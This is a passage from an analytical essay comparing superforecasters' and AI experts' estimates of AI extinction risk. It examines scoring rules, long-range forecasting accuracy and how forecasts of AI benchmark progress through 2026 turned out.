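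But predicting opinions is different from predicting events, and a participant could learn that an opponent was going to say 3% without understanding why. Also, if everybody assumes other people think roughly as they do, whoever is closest to the typical answer will predict best, whatever the truth is. The medians for extinction from any cause were 1% and 6%, so a person who believed 2% would have looked perceptive and a person who believed 32% would not. If the participants had all been AI safety researchers, the same test would probably have favored higher numbers. This could explain much of the result, but not all of it, since the best-predicting superforecasters were below both medians.

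People who predict others well do seem to be better forecasters. In a comment under the review he wrote with Leech, Yagudin quotes a later study in which measures based on comparing individuals with the consensus "proved valid as predictors of relative accuracy". So Clancy's result is some evidence of general forecasting skill, though not of skill at forecasting extinction in particular.

Clancy also argues that the participants who worry about AI seem to be pessimists in general. The tournament asked about natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that such an event would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. He infers that one side is biased, and thinks it is more likely to be the experts. Pessimists may be drawn to studying catastrophes, but he sees no reason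 why excessive optimists would do well in forecasting tournaments, where bad predictions lower their scores.

The correlation is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether the high or the low estimates are wrong. A 0.14% chance over 78 years amounts to about one such disaster every 56,000 years, and a 0.01% chance to about one every 780,000 years. The geological record might support either rate. Some of the difference may also arise because people who are comfortable writing 0.01% for one unlikely event tend to do so for others.

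Tournaments could also select for people who underrate disasters. Over three months most things stay the same, so forecasters who expect little change usually score well, and one version of the project's training warned them against predicting too much change. Feedback would correct a general excess of optimism, as Clancy says, but it is a weak check on very small probabilities. If a forecaster gives 0.4% to each of 50 unrelated events whose true chance is 3%, on average one or two would happen, but there is a 22% chance that none will, and then her record will look perfect.

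Clancy's last argument is about track records, though he calls the evidence scant. In a 2023 survey by Rhys, superforecasters and academics predicted the effects of development programs two to nine years ahead. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the answer. A 2014 report by Gary Ackerman is closer to the subject. In it, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up the probabilities and found that the low ends of the experts' ranges implied 1.23 attacks, the midpoints 2.75 and the high ends 5.4, while apparently only one attack occurred.

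One attack fits the low estimates somewhat better than the midpoints. If attacks happen independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly one attack when *m* are expected is *m* × e^(−*m*). That is 36% for the low estimates, 18% for the midpoints and about 2% for the high ends. The result should therefore double our odds on the low estimates relative to the midpoints, and it counts more heavily against the high ends. No superforecasters took part in Ackerman's exercise, so it can only suggest that biosecurity experts overestimate attacks. Extending the result to superforecasters is Clancy's own inference, which relies on their tournament estimates being similar to those of the less worried experts.

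Together, these arguments modestly favor the superforecasters, more clearly on biological risks than on AI. Even someone who accepted Clancy's three chances in four and applied them to AI would arrive at a higher estimate than the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Averaging the superforecasters' and experts' medians with those weights gives 0.75 × 0.38% + 0.25 × 3%, or about 1%, most of which comes from the experts' median.

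### Failed predictions of doom

A simpler argument for low estimates, which doesn't depend on the tournament, is that people have long predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. William Miller, an American preacher, convinced thousands of followers that Christ would return by 1844 and end the world as they knew it. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famine on that scale never came. If warnings of this kind have such a poor record, it is natural to start by assigning a new one a low probability.

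The standard reply is that the failure of past predictions of human extinction is no evidence of whether the risks were tiny or large. If one had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors will find that every past prediction failed either way.

This reply is weaker than it first appears because it does not cover predictions of smaller disasters. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would leave nine people in ten to remember that somebody had predicted it, so Ehrlich's failed prediction keeps nearly all its weight as evidence. This matters because the superforecasters and the AI experts also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe of that size is.

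Our survival so far may be evidence that the risk of extinction is low, even though we could not have observed our own extinction. Suppose someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a revolver that is either empty or has one bullet in its six chambers, and you think the two equally likely. You pull the trigger 20 times, spinning the cylinder each time, and survive. If the gun were loaded, the probability of surviving would have been (5/6)²⁰, or 2.6%, so it seems reasonable to conclude that the gun is almost certainly empty. Philosophers disagree about cases like this, but those who say your survival is not evidence, because you could not have observed the alternative, have to say that you should still think the gun is as likely to be loaded as not, which is hard to believe.

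The bigger problem with the argument is deciding which predictions to count. Miller calculated his date from the Book of Daniel, while those who worry about AI point to a technology that companies are building now. Some predicted catastrophes also don't happen because people heed the warnings. And even if we count all the predictions together, the record is too short to settle this dispute. Suppose that 100 serious and independent predictions of catastrophe have all failed. If each had a 3% chance of coming true, the chance that all would fail was 5%, and if each had a 2% chance, it was 13%. Such a record gives somebody who puts the risk of AI extinction at 50% good reason to lower that estimate a lot, but it is much less help in choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

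## Does accuracy over months carry over to forecasts of decades?

The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that ran for one to six months, but a 2022 forecast about extinction from AI by 2100 covers 78 years. Accuracy generally falls as the horizon lengthens, because small surprises accumulate and each one changes what can happen next. There is decent evidence on how quickly it falls over the first year, some for the next four years, and very little after that.

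### From one year to five

Luke Muehlhauser's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (Open Philanthropy, 2019) describes an unpublished Good Judgment Project analysis that compared forecasts made at different times before a question closed. It measured roughly how often people were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days.

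Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, though he adds that nobody can know. Questions that stayed open for over a year may also have been easier than the rest. And forecasting AI extinction requires telling apart small probabilities such as 0.38% and 3%, a skill that can't be measured by checking whether forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

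For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts for forecasts of up to 25 years. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he wrote the book, so its "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years and provide almost no evidence about longer horizons. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, for specialists and generalists alike, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. Tetlock later wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out", and people sometimes cite this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Muehlhauser checked the scores in the book and found a smaller drop than that sentence had led him to expect.

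Muehlhauser also looked for old forecasts of ten years or more that could now be scored, and found very few he could learn from. Many were too vague. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and another was for "reliable" weather forecasts at some point between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, for which his two sources disagreed. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. He commissioned a new study of such forecasts and had trouble learning from it too. So the lack of evidence for long-range skill is mostly due to how rarely anyone scored such forecasts, and shouldn't count heavily against the superforecasters.

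### Bombs and borders, 25 years later

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts on nuclear proliferation and national borders, the last of which came due in 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same and also forecast 40 possible border changes. Some participants had made the subject part of their careers (11 of the 34 in 1997 for nuclear weapons, 9 for borders), and the rest were well-educated generalists.

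The table gives average Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The benchmark is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the rate at which the events turned out to happen. It is hard to beat because nobody knew those rates in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Events that happened | Benchmark | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
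| Nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were still well ahead after 25 years. They had given an average probability of 72% to cases where a country did acquire the weapons and 9% to cases where it didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. On borders, the specialists had no advantage. Both groups beat the benchmark by about a third at five years, but by only about a tenth at 25.

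Long-range skill therefore seems possible on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons were easier to forecast than secession because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while secession has no comparable science. The danger from AI depends on both engineering and politics, so it is hard to say which case it resembles more. Where the study found a difference between specialists and generalists, the specialists did better, which makes the study hard to use in support of the superforecasters.

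These results deserve limited weight. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired nuclear weapons. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and none were superforecasters, since the title didn't exist yet. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of doing well, in what they call a "placid period of history". They also project the scores forward and estimate that after about 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than saying 50% to everything, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that strategy after 100 years. But that strategy is easy to beat when events are rare, since always saying 0% would do much better.

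The study also tested whether people add up risk correctly over time. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Participants who gave 10% or more for the first five years mostly raised their longer forecasts by less than this calculation would give. Superforecasters' medians for AI don't appear to show this error, which would make their figure for 2100 too low. They rise from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.38% by 2100, far more steeply than a constant annual risk would produce.

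### A disaster that did not happen

Tetlock and colleagues left out subjects where less than 5% of cases changed over 25 years, so their main results cannot cover anything as rare as extinction. They made one exception, for a 1997 question about how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

The nuclear specialists put the risk at 5% over the next ten years and 11% over the next 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war before 2007. Tetlock and colleagues note that we can't tell from a single run of history whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

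The superforecasters are in much the same position on AI as those specialists were on nuclear war. The group with the lower estimate looks slightly more accurate with each year that passes without a catastrophe, but a single catastrophe would make it look much less accurate. The two groups' nuclear forecasts were nearly the same for longer periods (29% and 30% for 50 years, 40% and 42% for 100 years), so knowing which group had scored better up to 2022 would not have helped anyone choose a figure for the century.

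### The first 38 questions

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct test, because the same people made short-range and long-range forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had come due, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the superforecasters with the experts answering questions in their own field.

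The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, and both were too optimistic about green technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

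Participants did better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

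In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than other volunteers on questions that resolved within a year. They had no such lead over people who knew the subject on technical questions two or three years out. The difference in opponents may explain this just as well as the longer horizon does.

The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of extinction risk by 2100. The most accurate group did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate, and every correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero.

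Accuracy and risk estimates did not move together across the participants. This weakens the argument that we should believe the superforecasters' low figure because better forecasters see less risk, and also the opposing argument that those who understood recent events best see more risk. Clancy observed that the people who best predicted one another's answers gave the lowest extinction estimates, but no such pattern has appeared so far for accuracy in predicting events.

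However, there could be a real relationship that the data are too weak to show. Nearly everyone in the tournament was good at forecasting, which could hide the relationship. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best, even though it matters a lot for who becomes a professional. The 38 questions, some of them closely related, also give only a noisy measure of anyone's skill.

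To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of extinction risk is 0.5 in the general population. In a group whose skill varies only a third as much, the correlation falls to about 0.19. If 40% of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions reflects real skill, the observed correlation should be about 0.12. With 169 people, a correlation at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in eight. So a study of this group could easily miss a relationship that is strong in the general population.

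The finding is therefore best read as failing to support either camp's appeal to skill, and as only weak evidence that skill is irrelevant. More questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts, which should help show whether skill matters.

### Why ordinary scores say little about tiny probabilities

Even a perfect record on everyday questions would not be enough to settle the dispute between estimates of 0.38% and 3%, because it takes a great many events to tell such small probabilities apart.

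Imagine a long list of independent events, all with the same small chance of happening, and two people who put that chance at 0.38% and 3%. Whenever an event fails to happen, the evidence shifts toward the lower figure by a factor of 0.9962 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03. Whenever one does happen, the evidence shifts toward the higher figure by a factor of 0.03 ÷ 0.0038, or about 7.9. If the lower figure is true, the logarithm of the odds in its favor grows on average by

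0.9962 × ln(0.9962 ÷ 0.97) − 0.0038 × ln(0.03 ÷ 0.0038) ≈ 0.0187

with each event on the list. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 3, so it takes about 160 resolved questions to get there. If 3% is true, the average growth in the other direction is 0.0361, and about 83 questions are enough.

Chance could still make the comparison inconclusive. With 160 questions and a true rate of 0.38%, there is a 54% chance that none of the events happens, which would favor the lower figure by 71 to 1. One event would reduce this to about 9 to 1, and two would leave the odds nearly even. The groups' estimates for AI catastrophe, 2.13% and 12%, would take fewer questions to tell apart, about 45 if the lower one is true and about 26 if the higher one is.

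These numbers assume that the events are independent and that skill at judging them carries over at least partly to judging the risk of AI extinction. Ten questions about AI over the next few years would not be independent, because one surprise could decide most of them. No published record contains anywhere near 160 independent questions of this kind.

The Brier score makes matters worse. If the true chance is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.38% raises her expected score by

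(0.03 − 0.0038)² ≈ 0.0007.

She would lose as much by giving a coin toss a 47.4% chance of heads instead of 50%. The superforecasters' lead over ordinary forecasters in the fourth year of the IARPA contest was at least 30 times larger than this loss. So a forecaster could win such a contest while understating every very small probability by a factor of eight, and neither she nor the organizers would find out from her score.

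Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different rule, logarithmic scoring, for anyone who wants forecasters to avoid missing cataclysms. A forecaster who gives probability *f* to an event pays a penalty of −ln(*f*) if it happens, which is 5.6 for a forecast of 0.38% and 3.5 for a forecast of 3%. Under this rule, saying 0.38% when the truth is 3% adds about twice as much to the average penalty as the opposite mistake, whereas the Brier score penalizes both equally. But logarithmic scoring can't reduce the number of questions needed. The difference between two people's total logarithmic scores is exactly the logarithm of the odds calculated above, so the figures of 160 and 83 questions are already based on this rule.

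### Paying people to predict one another

Scoring extinction forecasts against the outcome would also give forecasters a bad incentive. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an adviser who estimates the risk that a firm will go bankrupt and is paid only if it doesn't. She does best by saying zero, whatever she believes. A forecaster whose reward for an extinction forecast arrives in 2100 has the same incentive to say zero.

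For the distant dates, FRI used reciprocal scoring, in which the reward doesn't depend on the outcome. Karger and colleagues propose splitting forecasters into two groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median, so the organizers can pay as soon as the forecasts are in.

People can agree without being right. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They can write 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Once all three settle on one of these answers, none of them gains by changing their own. The proposed solution is to include someone, say Anna, whom the others know to be conscientious. Bob and Charlie then have to do the careful work to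 match her.

The solution also assumes that everyone who does the careful work expects the others who do it to reach the same answer. That may be reasonable for next month's oil price, but on AI extinction, two groups of diligent people worked for months and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

Scoring forecasters on how well they match other people's answers also risks rewarding conformity. Lehmann explains this with a game in which players earn points for giving a picture the same label. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because few others will know the species. Similarly, an AI researcher who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 0.5% would score better by writing 0.5%. Scoring against a group's median instead of a single partner's answer helps somewhat, because a median is often more accurate than most of the individual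 forecasts behind it.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering the same private information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But one person's discovery doesn't move the team's median much. To shift it substantially, about half the team would have to find the information and accept it. In the tournament, pressure to conform might have moved unusual opinions closer to the rest of each group, but nobody has measured how much.

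The experiment in which reciprocal scoring matched ordinary scoring offers only limited reassurance. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten things about four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The reciprocal group tried to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. Its central estimates were as accurate as those of the group scored on outcomes, but it did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered the full range of possible values each person gave. Both groups did better than people given no incentive.

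Lehmann points out that this differs slightly from the method as proposed, in which two groups of equals predict each other. Here, amateurs predicted a panel they had reason to think was close to the truth, so guessing the panel's answer was little different from guessing the right one. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this type. He calls the reciprocal scoring results very promising, but he finds the evidence for these methods as a whole sparse and weak, and does not yet recommend using any of them for policy. He does cite one study more relevant to AI forecasts, in which Atanasov and others found that scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts improved their accuracy on low-probability events about as much as Brier scoring did.

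### Percentages or odds

Incentives also can't help much if the answer is determined by how the question is asked, as it seemed to be in FRI's survey of the public. When respondents gave percentages, they typically put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at several percent. FRI later showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million.

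Neither answer deserves much trust. One of the examples gave a random newborn a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States, so the typical respondent rated the end of humanity as less likely than that. That estimate is also about 270 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from natural diseases alone. The respondents probably had no definite probability in mind and based their answers on the form of the question.

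The Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, and readers of its announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One suspected that the long list of tiny probabilities caused the effect. Another expected the effect to persist without the list, because percentages draw people toward numbers between 1 and 99, while in daily life people see odds mainly for very unlikely events like winning the lottery. An experiment could easily separate the two explanations.

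The answer format also distorted the results of Tetlock's 25-year study. Participants had to give probabilities in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, with instructions to round down to 0 if a probability seemed closer to 0 than to 0.1. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Some participants complained that the scale was too coarse. Someone who believed 3% would have given the same answer as someone who believed 0.38%.

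The tournament's participants could enter any small number, so that problem doesn't apply to them, but they might have given different estimates if asked for odds. If the format shifted both groups' estimates by the same factor, the experts' estimate would still be eight times the superforecasters'. That ratio isn't enough for someone who wants to adopt a probability, though, because a tenfold shift would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into 0.04% or 3.8%.

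## How well have superforecasters predicted AI progress?

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked every few months, unlike forecasts of extinction by 2100. Larsen is right that superforecasters have a poor record on AI progress. In 2022 they expected much slower progress than occurred, and in 2025 they did so again. AI experts also underestimated progress both times, though their 2022 forecasts were noticeably better than the superforecasters'.

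### Four questions from 2022

Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted what AI systems would score on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute later calculated the probability each group had given to the progress that occurred.

| Test | What it consists of | Superforecasters | Experts |
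|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | High-school contest problems, with no answers to choose from | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, up to professional level | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about passages thousands of words long | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance, which AI systems reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
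| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants gave these probabilities indirectly. For a quantity like a test score, they gave five values, which they thought the result had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. A curve through the five points gives a probability for any range of scores. For example, if a forecaster's 75% value is 80 and her 95% value is 90, she gives a 25% chance to a score above 80 and a 5% chance to a score above 90, so she gives roughly a 15% chance to a score of 85 or higher. For the Olympiad, participants forecast a year, and the table shows the probability they put on gold by 2025.

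Three of the four results landed in the top tenth of the superforecasters' range, and the fourth landed in roughly the top fifth. Giving 9% to one thing that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, but a well-calibrated forecaster should see only about one result in ten land in the top tenth of her range. The experts were surprised less often. They had given QuALITY's result almost even odds, and only the Olympiad result greatly surprised them. On each question, they gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

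### Forecasts since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. This is a broader group than the 30 or so AI experts of 2022. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters.

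*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd is not a neutral judge, since he is on the panel and had argued in early 2025 that AI matching human abilities might arrive by 2030, but he also lists his own misses. The table combines his results with the institute's reports and gives each group's median forecast where these sources include it.

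| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Close to experts | 31% | 27% | 40% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | Close to experts | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | Below 23% | 14% | Below 23% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
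| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | Not stated | Not stated | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that range from strong undergraduate to specialist level and can take experts hours or days to solve. When the panel first answered in mid-2025, the best score was 19%. The year-end result was not a great surprise, since the median expert had given about a one in four chance to a score above 41%. Progress in 2026 was far more surprising, as AI systems scored 94% by September. The median expert had given only a one in four chance to a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

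The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, looks even further off, partly because the test is so small. In late 2025, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. A reader pointed out under the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems. Scores of 14%, 33% and 53% therefore correspond to about two, five and eight problems solved. Progress was still faster than the panel expected, but the four years of progress it forecast between 2026 and 2030 amounted to only about three more problems.

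METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a system can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. It calls this the system's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon was an hour and a half. Superforecasters expected the longest horizon to reach three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

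The revenue forecasts are for annualized revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a test score because customers have to find the product worth paying for. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was modestly too low, but revenue passed it about five months early. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

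His comparison includes one miss that probably shouldn't count. Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the panelists had seen an estimate of 2% for late 2024, which was later replaced with a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Since 5.7% falls within that range, the forecast may have been low mainly because the 2024 estimate was too low.

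Todd says superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress more than experts did, which is true of 2022 but hard to see in these newer questions. On FrontierMath, Murphy and colleagues report similar forecasts from superforecasters and experts, with the public well behind both. On time horizons, superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

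The superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the experts. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the two groups' forecasts ended up nearly the same. This suggests that the superforecasters do learn from AI progress, although they had more room to rise because they started lower.

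### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September of that year, the panel estimated how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

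About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. By October, as Todd notes, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. AI researchers had been far more skeptical than the typical panelist. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

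But the panel's question won't measure this error properly. It counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so the earliest possible date is September 2028, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Everyone who gave a low probability for 2027 will therefore get a good score, even people who thought AI would never do original mathematics.

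In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explained that he cut his forecast for 2027 to 2% after reading the prize rules. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either group, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. This is good forecasting, and it shows that a forecaster can score well by reading a question carefully, without any special insight into AI. Others gave low forecasts for worse reasons. Many noted that only one problem had been solved in 25 years, or argued that current systems could not produce deep new concepts. Even the forecasts for 2030 may score well by accident, since the one earlier prize was awarded more than seven years after the solution was published.

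### Errors in the other direction

Superforecasters don't always underestimate new technology. On climate questions in 2022, forecasters expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, and expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon capture in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

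The superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the experts for both climate technology and AI. This made them more accurate than the experts on hydrogen and carbon capture, but less accurate on AI. It looks like a general habit of discounting claims about technology. If so, their errors on AI are not good evidence that they misjudge AI in particular, and adjusting all their technology forecasts toward faster progress would have made the climate ones worse.

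Some forecasters did get AI benchmarks about right. In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest invited people to forecast the coming year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress and runs FrontierMath, analyzed the results with AI Digest and others. The participants mostly came through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

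| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
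| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who already believed in fast progress were thus roughly right about benchmarks, though they still underestimated revenue by almost half. Their uncertainty was also reasonable. Participants could give a range they were 80% sure contained the result, and about 86% of the ranges did for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, but only 58% did for revenue.

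The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low and the median afterward was about 10 points too high, so the overall median ended up close to the actual score. The LEAP panel had more recent information when it gave its lower forecast of 31%, but it also started from a lower score, 19%, because it used Epoch AI's own test of the models instead of OpenAI's.

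Participants who expected fast AI progress were not clearly more accurate, either. Those who expected machines to surpass people after 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Unlike the superforecasters, AI 2027 overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, and a later update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), puts it at 70–90%. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, progress has so far been between what the superforecasters and AI 2027 predicted, and on most measures a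 good deal closer to AI 2027.

Superforecasters and experts have a better record on the wider economy. As Todd notes, AI has not yet had large effects on economic growth or employment, and most forecasters did not expect it to. The LEAP panel likewise expected no great loss of jobs by 2027. This success counts somewhat in the forecasters' favor, because whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what people let it do. But it is easy to forecast that total employment will not change dramatically within two years, and economic effects could lag behind capabilities.

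The AI Digest participants gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, and this miss is more worrying than the benchmark scores. Epoch AI adds that in a separate study, superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with dangerous biological work.

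### Why the forecasts were too low

The best-supported explanation is that forecasters expected fast progress to slow down. The habit of expecting little change helps on short-term political questions, but in a field that is already changing quickly, it leads people to predict a return to a more normal pace. Hadshar, who compared the tournament with an Epoch AI model, quotes one team that discussed a 44-fold gain in the efficiency of image-recognition software over seven years and wrote that "such levels usually revert to the mean." The same team thought the cost of training the largest models had stayed around $10 million for the previous few years.

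Panelists in the LEAP survey who gave low forecasts for FrontierMath reasoned the same way. They thought the fastest progress was over and scores were approaching a plateau. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, because he didn't know which would continue, and the faster one did. Anyone who hedges between two trends will be somewhat wrong whichever continues, so the error was understandable, but it was avoidable. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did not beat a rule that simply extended recent trends.

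Todd also blames a mistake about scale. He had not fully appreciated that AI progress tends to be steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. After a rise from 2% to 4%, someone who thinks in percentage points would expect 6% next, rather than 8%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so one alternative is to assume that the odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed, grow by a constant factor.

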